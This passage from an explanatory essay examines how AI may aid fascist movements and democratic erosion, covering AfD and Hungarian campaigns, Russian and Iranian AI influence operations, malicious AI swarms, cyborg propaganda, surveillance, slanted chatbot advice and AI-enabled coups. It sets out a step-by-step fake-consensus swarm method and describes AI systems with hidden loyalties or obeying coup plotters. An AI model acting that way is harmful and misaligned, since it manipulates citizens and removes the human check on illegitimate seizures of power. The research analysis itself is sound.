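The other parties faced their first test in October, when the new parliament chose its president. Tobias Rausch of the AfD won, possibly with votes from the Christian Democrats (CDU), the conservative party that had led the state government. According to Deutschlandfunk's *CDU will Plenarsaal verlassen* (2026), the CDU then announced that it would leave the chamber during the vote for state premier. The CDU is in roughly the same position as the conservative parties that had to choose whether to deal with fascists in the 1930s, though the office at stake is state premier rather than head of a national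 government.

Parliament was due to vote on 8 December 2026 on whether Ulrich Siegmund would become the AfD's first state premier. He needed an absolute majority of 42 votes, three more than his party had. That requirement applies only to the first two of up to three rounds, as Kissmann (2026) explains in *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab*, so the other parties had a strong reason to unite behind one candidate before a third. The day before the vote, they were still looking for one, according to The Straits Times' *German parties hunt for consensus candidate to block AfD's Siegmund* (2026).

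The AfD's result does not show that AI content won it votes. The polling institute Infratest dimap had already put the party at about 39% in Saxony-Anhalt a year before the election, so most of the rise since 2021 came before the final campaign. The AfD had used AI before then too, but so much else happened in those five years that AI's effect cannot be separated out from the vote total. Orbán's defeat likewise does not prove that AI propaganda fails, since by the same reasoning Siegmund's success would prove that it works.

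### Foreign operations

The effect of AI on propagandists' work is easier to see in covert foreign campaigns, because investigators can sometimes compare the same operation before and after it adopts the technology. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Generative propaganda* for a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

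At this site, AI increased the quantity of propaganda without a visible loss of quality. The comparison has no control group, and the owners might have added money or staff at the same time. It also measures the site's output, not its ordinary readership. The survey participants read the articles because researchers asked them to.

OpenAI described two newer operations in October 2026, when it banned the accounts involved. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Russian operators had set up a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but its AI-written comments on social media attracted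 little attention.

In both cases the operators were most successful when they relied on someone else's credibility, such as that of a real institute's employees or an existing publication. AI made the documents and comments easy to produce, but people still need a reason to read a comment from an unknown account.

The Russian operations in Hungary had the same difficulty. EDMO describes three campaigns that researchers attributed to a group called Storm-1516. Each used a newly created news site to accuse a critic of Orbán of scandalous conduct, such as involvement with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A different network posted fake videos in English, an unlikely choice of language for influencing Hungarians. Suspicious email accounts then sent many of those posts to the fact-checking site Lakmusz. The senders may have wanted a public rebuttal, because it would spread the story and make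 the operation look more powerful than it was.

### Missing campaigns and missing comparisons

Investigators can miss propaganda campaigns or find them late. Only two days before Hungary voted, Lakmusz's *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints* reported a network of roughly 80 Facebook and TikTok pages promoting Fidesz's messages. OpenAI can detect misuse of its own services, but not what someone does with a freely available model on a private computer. The campaigns that investigators find are probably clumsier than average, which would make AI propaganda look less effective than it is.

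News coverage introduces the opposite error, because journalists write about the most shocking and most viewed videos and rarely about operations that reached nobody. The two errors do not necessarily cancel out.

The effect of even a public campaign is hard to measure without a comparison. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording appeared in which the leader of Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss buying votes. The law restricted campaigning by then, so his party had trouble responding. Two late polls had put its rival, Smer, ahead by 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and Smer won by 4.9. Demény and colleagues regard the wider margin as a visible effect of the recording.

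A shift in the polls after a fake video could easily have another cause. In a poll of 1,000 people, the sampling error on the gap between two parties with about 20% each is roughly four points in either direction, and people who decide late add further uncertainty. Ireland's 2025 presidential election shows that such shifts may mean little. A fake video released three days before the vote appeared to show Catherine Connolly withdrawing, and her support in the polls fell from 44% to 40%. She then won 63% of first-preference votes. The video did cause confusion, and many people would have blamed it if she had narrowly lost.

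Hungary may offer a better test because the anonymous war videos targeted a single constituency. Some were played about 200,000 times, although the constituency had only 76,000 eligible voters. A researcher could compare the change in the Fidesz vote there with the change in similar constituencies nearby, much as economists did with the route of the Nazi marches. The comparison would be imperfect because the justice minister was standing there and his allies concentrated other advertisements on the same voters. Ideally, the videos would be shown in randomly chosen areas, but no platform should agree to that during an election.

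In experiments, AI had its largest effects on opinion through conversations of several minutes, in which a model answered each person's objections. The Hungarian and German campaigns also do not test this form of AI, because the parties published videos and images for people to view as they scrolled. If a party or government held such conversations with voters in private, outside observers would have no view counts to check and might not detect the conversations at all.

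## Arguments and models about what automation would change

Researchers who fear for democracy usually have something more capable in mind than the videos and images of the Hungarian and German campaigns: software that runs its own accounts, talks to people and changes tactics with little supervision. Few real cases of this exist, so the debate relies heavily on arguments and simulations. A fascist movement has at least six things to do, and AI would help with some of them much more than with others:

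| Task | What AI makes cheaper | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Gain attention | Posts, images and videos in any style and quantity | An audience with time to look at them |
| Recruit | Long conversations with many sympathisers at once | Someone the recruit knows and trusts |
| Organise locally | Invitations, schedules, membership records | Branches, meetings and marches |
| Intimidate | Online abuse, identifying opponents | Physical violence |
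| Win elite allies | Signs of popular support, real or fake | Politicians and owners who expect to gain from a deal |
| Hold power | Monitoring, censorship, paperwork | Soldiers, police and officials who obey |

AI saves the most work in producing words and pictures, which the Nazis already had plenty of. Emil Wissner could recruit his fellow gymnasts because they knew him, and the SA could break up a meeting because it had men to send. A chatbot can write invitations and send reminders, but a branch still needs members to attend its meetings.

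It is harder to judge whether automation would help a movement win elite allies. Papen wanted Hitler for his votes in the Reichstag, which online enthusiasm would not have supplied. But politicians also have to guess at a movement's strength between elections. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia, warns that journalists and policymakers who treat social media as a measure of public opinion could mistake a manufactured consensus for a real one. A conservative leader who made that mistake might offer a movement a deal too early and make it respectable, as Giolitti did for the Fascists in 1921.

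### How a fake consensus would work

Daniel Thilo Schroeder, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, also led the article that made this worry well known, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025). The article defines an AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts were fairly easy to detect because they tended to post the same words at the same times.

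The danger that concerns Schroeder and colleagues most is a fake consensus. In outline, it would develop like this:

1. The swarm identifies communities and learns what their members believe and how they talk.
2. Its accounts join several of these communities and behave like ordinary members.
3. They express the same view in different words in each community, and like one another's posts.
4. The platform's ranking system treats this activity as popularity and shows the posts to more people.
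5. Real users see apparently unconnected people agreeing, sometimes across party lines, and move towards what seems to be the normal view.
6. Some of them repeat it, so that part of the consensus becomes real.
7. The swarm observes which versions worked and adjusts.

The fifth step works because following other people is usually sensible. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a claim is true, and each commenter is right 60% of the time. If *n* people independently agree, the odds that they are right are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)ⁿ, or about 58 to 1 for ten people. But the reader would see the same ten comments if one operator ran all ten accounts. The odds would then be only 1.5 to 1 if the operator were honest, and the comments would be no evidence at all if the operator were lying.

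A swarm could also pose as its targets' political opponents. American partisans already greatly overestimate how many of their opponents would break democratic rules, and fake opponents calling for such rule-breaking could increase that overestimate. Nobody seems to have tested this tactic, but it would exploit fear of opponents more directly than praise for the targets' own leader does.

Schroeder and colleagues describe two other harms relevant to democratic breakdown. Thousands of artificial accounts could abuse a journalist or politician until the target withdraws from public life. Swarms could also spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election, seem acceptable. They call all these harms conditional, because much depends on how platforms rank posts and on whether people retreat to smaller groups and news outlets they trust.

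The historical comparison by Schroeder and colleagues is less convincing. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that paid people to run fake accounts, tried to influence the American election. Only 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues say the cost and slowness of human operators limited the campaign, and that AI can overcome both. But if so few people saw most of the posts, the main problem was finding an audience, which better writing only partly solves.

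Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of capability:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Assisted production | Writes or translates messages for human operators |
| Coordinated personas | Maintains many distinct fake identities, under human direction |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision |
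| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its own intermediate aims and divides up the work |

The website with ties to Russia that used AI to rewrite news articles was an example of assisted production. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues treat a swarm that revises its goals as speculative. Investigators would find higher levels of automation harder to recognise than lower ones, so the lack of known cases at those higher levels is only moderately reassuring.

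### What the simulations assume

Since real swarms are hard to observe, researchers have simulated them. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) tested whether several hostile accounts persuade better than one. They put 12 AI agents with invented personalities on a small simulated social network for six rounds. The agents held views from −3 (strongly opposed) to +3 (strongly in favour) on a policy such as labelling AI content. In each round they wrote short posts, voted on one another's posts and updated their views.

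From the second round on, each agent saw four posts by ordinary agents and one by a hostile account. In some trials one account wrote all the hostile posts, and in others four accounts divided them. Agents viewed hostile posts 60 times in both versions (12 agents × 5 rounds), so neither version had greater reach.

With four small AI models, the four accounts moved opinion by 0.057 points more than the single account did (uncertainty range −0.009 to 0.125). With three larger models, the difference was −0.040 points (−0.113 to 0.035). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, so four accounts were not reliably more persuasive than one when the audience saw the same number of posts.

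This result is a fair warning against assuming that more accounts alone make a message persuasive, but it barely tests the argument about fake consensus. Each agent saw only one hostile post per round, so none ever saw several hostile accounts agreeing side by side. A real swarm would also use its extra accounts to reach more people, which the experiment deliberately prevented. The experiment used agents rather than people, and Usman and Williamson are clear that their results don't estimate effects on humans.

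A much larger simulation has a different limitation. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated whole influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. They measure a campaign's influence by running the simulation twice:

influence = movement towards the campaign's goal with propagandists − movement without them

When a simulated agent sees a post, an AI model rates it, and a preset rule determines whether and how that rating changes the agent's belief. Researchers can use the simulation to trace how a message spreads under different assumptions about a platform, but not to learn how easily people change their minds, since they have to assume that in advance. Olejnik and colleagues say the simulation does not estimate real persuasion.

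Simulations are better evidence of what AI agents can do than of how an audience would respond. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), agents with minimal information about one another coordinated almost as strongly as agents that planned together. If this holds outside the simulation, an operator would not need to direct every account, and investigators would have fewer instructions to trace.

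### Real people, AI-written posts

Artificial accounts lack the trust that the Nazis' local recruiters had among people who knew them, but real supporters can provide it. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many verified human accounts post messages that AI has written from central instructions.

The organisers might tell supporters to oppose a tax bill. AI then writes thousands of posts, one in each supporter's own style, and each supporter approves theirs with a couple of taps. The organisers watch the reactions and revise their instructions. Friends see someone they know expressing an opinion in roughly his usual voice, and cannot tell that thousands of other people received the same instructions.

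Companies already sell parts of this. LogiVote generates individual comments for people to post on their own accounts, and the journalist Rory White, one of Kunst's co-authors, investigated the company and confirmed that it had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Another company, Greenfly, advertises that it can "synchronize an army of advocates". Client lists and advertisements are evidence of a market, but not that the products change anyone's mind.

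Kunst and colleagues suggest that the participants could be seen as citizens who pool their limited influence, much as workers do in a union, against politicians and celebrities with far larger audiences. They could also be seen as mouthpieces who lend their names to opinions they did not form. Parties have long given their members leaflets to hand out, but people know where a leaflet comes from. Here the coordination is hidden, and a government that tried to ban it would have to restrict what real citizens may post.

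Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect operations that combine AI with local people to appear before fully autonomous swarms, because local people contribute judgement, credibility and knowledge of the language. AI models still perform poorly in many African languages, which hinders both propagandists who rely on AI alone and the automated systems meant to detect them.

A movement needs supporters before it can use them this way, so cyborg propaganda should help a large party or a government more than a small sect. It may also have more effect on the supporters who post it than on the people who read it. Arendt thought Nazi propaganda worked largely by organising believers and giving them things to do, and a supporter who posts for the party every day under his own name has made a public commitment. This second point is a guess, since tests of AI propaganda have so far measured its effects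 on readers.

### The case against alarm

Many political scientists think these fears are exaggerated. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to reinforce people's habits more than it changes them. They predict that most people will go on seeing little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce on a large scale.

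*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) makes a fuller version of this argument about elections. AI can increase the number of posts, but it doesn't give people more time to read them. Most people rely on a few familiar sources. Those who consume falsehoods generally go looking for them, and the internet already offers more than they can read. Propagandists also rarely need sophisticated fakes, because an old photograph with a misleading caption is usually enough.

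Simon and Altay add evidence that campaigns persuade very few people. In one American experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. These experiments took place in real campaigns, where people could ignore the message, so they are a better guide to ordinary propaganda than studies that pay people to read it.

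The sceptical arguments are a poorer guide to an AI that people use every day. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), an earlier statement of the sceptical case, mentions the idea that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them only in a footnote, and calls it "entirely speculative". Personal agents that remember their users and act for them have since come into wide use, and most of the evidence on both sides predates them.

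Simon and Altay reply that even very close relationships seldom change people's politics. Couples tend to agree because people choose partners with similar views, and there is little evidence that partners change each other's minds. By this reasoning, chatbots probably can't convert people either. But few spouses try to persuade each other systematically, whereas chatbots instructed to persuade have changed strangers' opinions in minutes, although most of the change later faded. People will probably also choose agents that agree with them, as they do with partners. This would make conversion less likely, but it could make existing extremists more confident.

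The sceptics also suspect that AI persuades best when the facts support its case. PsyPost reports that chatbots in the Canadian and Polish election experiments lost more than half their persuasive power when they could not use facts and evidence. But the experiments with expert debaters showed that false claims a chatbot presents as facts can also persuade people.

A more serious problem is that most of the sceptical case is about elections. Simon and Altay quote a review which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is concentrated among "a narrow fringe with strong motivations to seek out such information". This is reassuring about the average voter, but a fascist movement starts by recruiting from such a fringe. It doesn't have to change what these people read if it can turn them into members. The sceptics could fairly reply that fake comrades cannot attend a march and that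 the fringe already has plenty of propaganda.

Both sides would probably agree that the danger varies by country. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive news media. Mali has much weaker safeguards against false information. But only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits how many people a swarm could reach directly.

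AI could also increase demand for extremist politics without any propaganda, by making people fear for their jobs. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It measured each person's exposure by how easily machines could do the jobs that person would probably have had before robots spread, and by how fast the country was adopting robots. It used those earlier jobs because automation may already have pushed people into different ones. People who were more exposed were more likely to support the radical right. The study concerned factory robots, and exposure to automation is not the same as fear of it. As of late 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States, but workers may well become afraid before many of them lose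 their jobs. Even heavy job losses would not necessarily help the radical right, since the German unemployed of 1932 mostly turned to the left.

### Surveillance and control

Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to affect politics most by making monitoring and content production cheaper for groups with limited means, and by letting governments build their preferred narratives into AI systems. A government can use AI in these ways without persuading anyone.

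Cheap monitoring changes how harshly a government has to punish its opponents. A simple calculation is:

expected cost of dissent = chance of being identified × punishment

A 1% chance of ten years in prison carries about the same expected prison time as a 50% chance of ten weeks. A government that can identify half the people at a demonstration could therefore deter as many people with fines or lost jobs as it once could with long sentences. Mild penalties also attract less attention, which suits an elected leader who wants to weaken democracy gradually. If fear makes people more pessimistic about the risks, as it did in Zimbabwe, cameras may deter them even if the cameras often fail to identify people.

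Democracies already have AI tools that a government could abuse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. Several features that help a government abuse such systems appeared under both democratic and autocratic governments. Officials combined administrative records for police use, regulation left gaps, and staff failed to carry out the human checks meant to prevent mistakes. Responsibility was sometimes spread across so many agencies and companies that nobody could be held to account.

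Six cases chosen partly because they were well documented cannot show how common these problems are. The comparison also groups a Dutch system called SlimmeCheck with Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to select targets and whose errors are far more dangerous. Still, the findings suggest that an elected leader with authoritarian aims might inherit much of what he needs. His predecessors may have connected the databases for good reasons, so he would only have to change who is looked up in them.

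Governments can also influence what chatbots tell people. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese state-coordinated media appear in AI training data, and that extra training on this material makes open models more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a formal model of how an AI adviser might slant its answers. In the model, people who know more receive more informative and less slanted advice. Distortion matters most for people whose political preferences and factual beliefs point in different directions, and less for committed partisans, whose preferences and beliefs agree. If the model is right, slanted advice would do the most damage among people who might otherwise have changed sides.

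### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many people to carry out orders. When the nationalist official Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops took over Berlin in March 1920, senior civil servants refused to work for him, a general strike shut the city down, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

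"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A head of government or company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or civil service later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

An invented example shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose that a coup needs everyone involved to obey, and that each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing:

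chance that nobody refuses = 0.95ⁿ

Suppose a coup needs everyone involved to comply, and each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6% with 100 people and about 60% with ten. Real coups can survive some refusals, and refusals are not independent, because people take courage from one another. But involving fewer people would still remove many of the points at which a plot can fail. Unlike a thousand people, a thousand copies of one AI model are likely to make the same choice, so they might all refuse an illegal order or all carry it out.

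Davidson and his co-authors argue that a partly automated army might be enough for a coup, even though armies still consist mainly of people and software cannot occupy a parliament building. They point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Their argument depends on AI and robots becoming far more capable than current military systems, and on no rival within the country having equally good ones. They are warning about decisions that armies and AI companies have yet to make. The argument has little to do with fascism in the usual sense, since such a coup would not need a mass movement.

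One proposal is for developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, and for independent experts to check the systems for hidden loyalties. Such systems might resist an open coup more reliably than frightened soldiers would. They would be less useful against a takeover that looked legal, as Hitler's largely did. Most German officials and soldiers obeyed the new government, and an AI trained to obey the law might have done the same.
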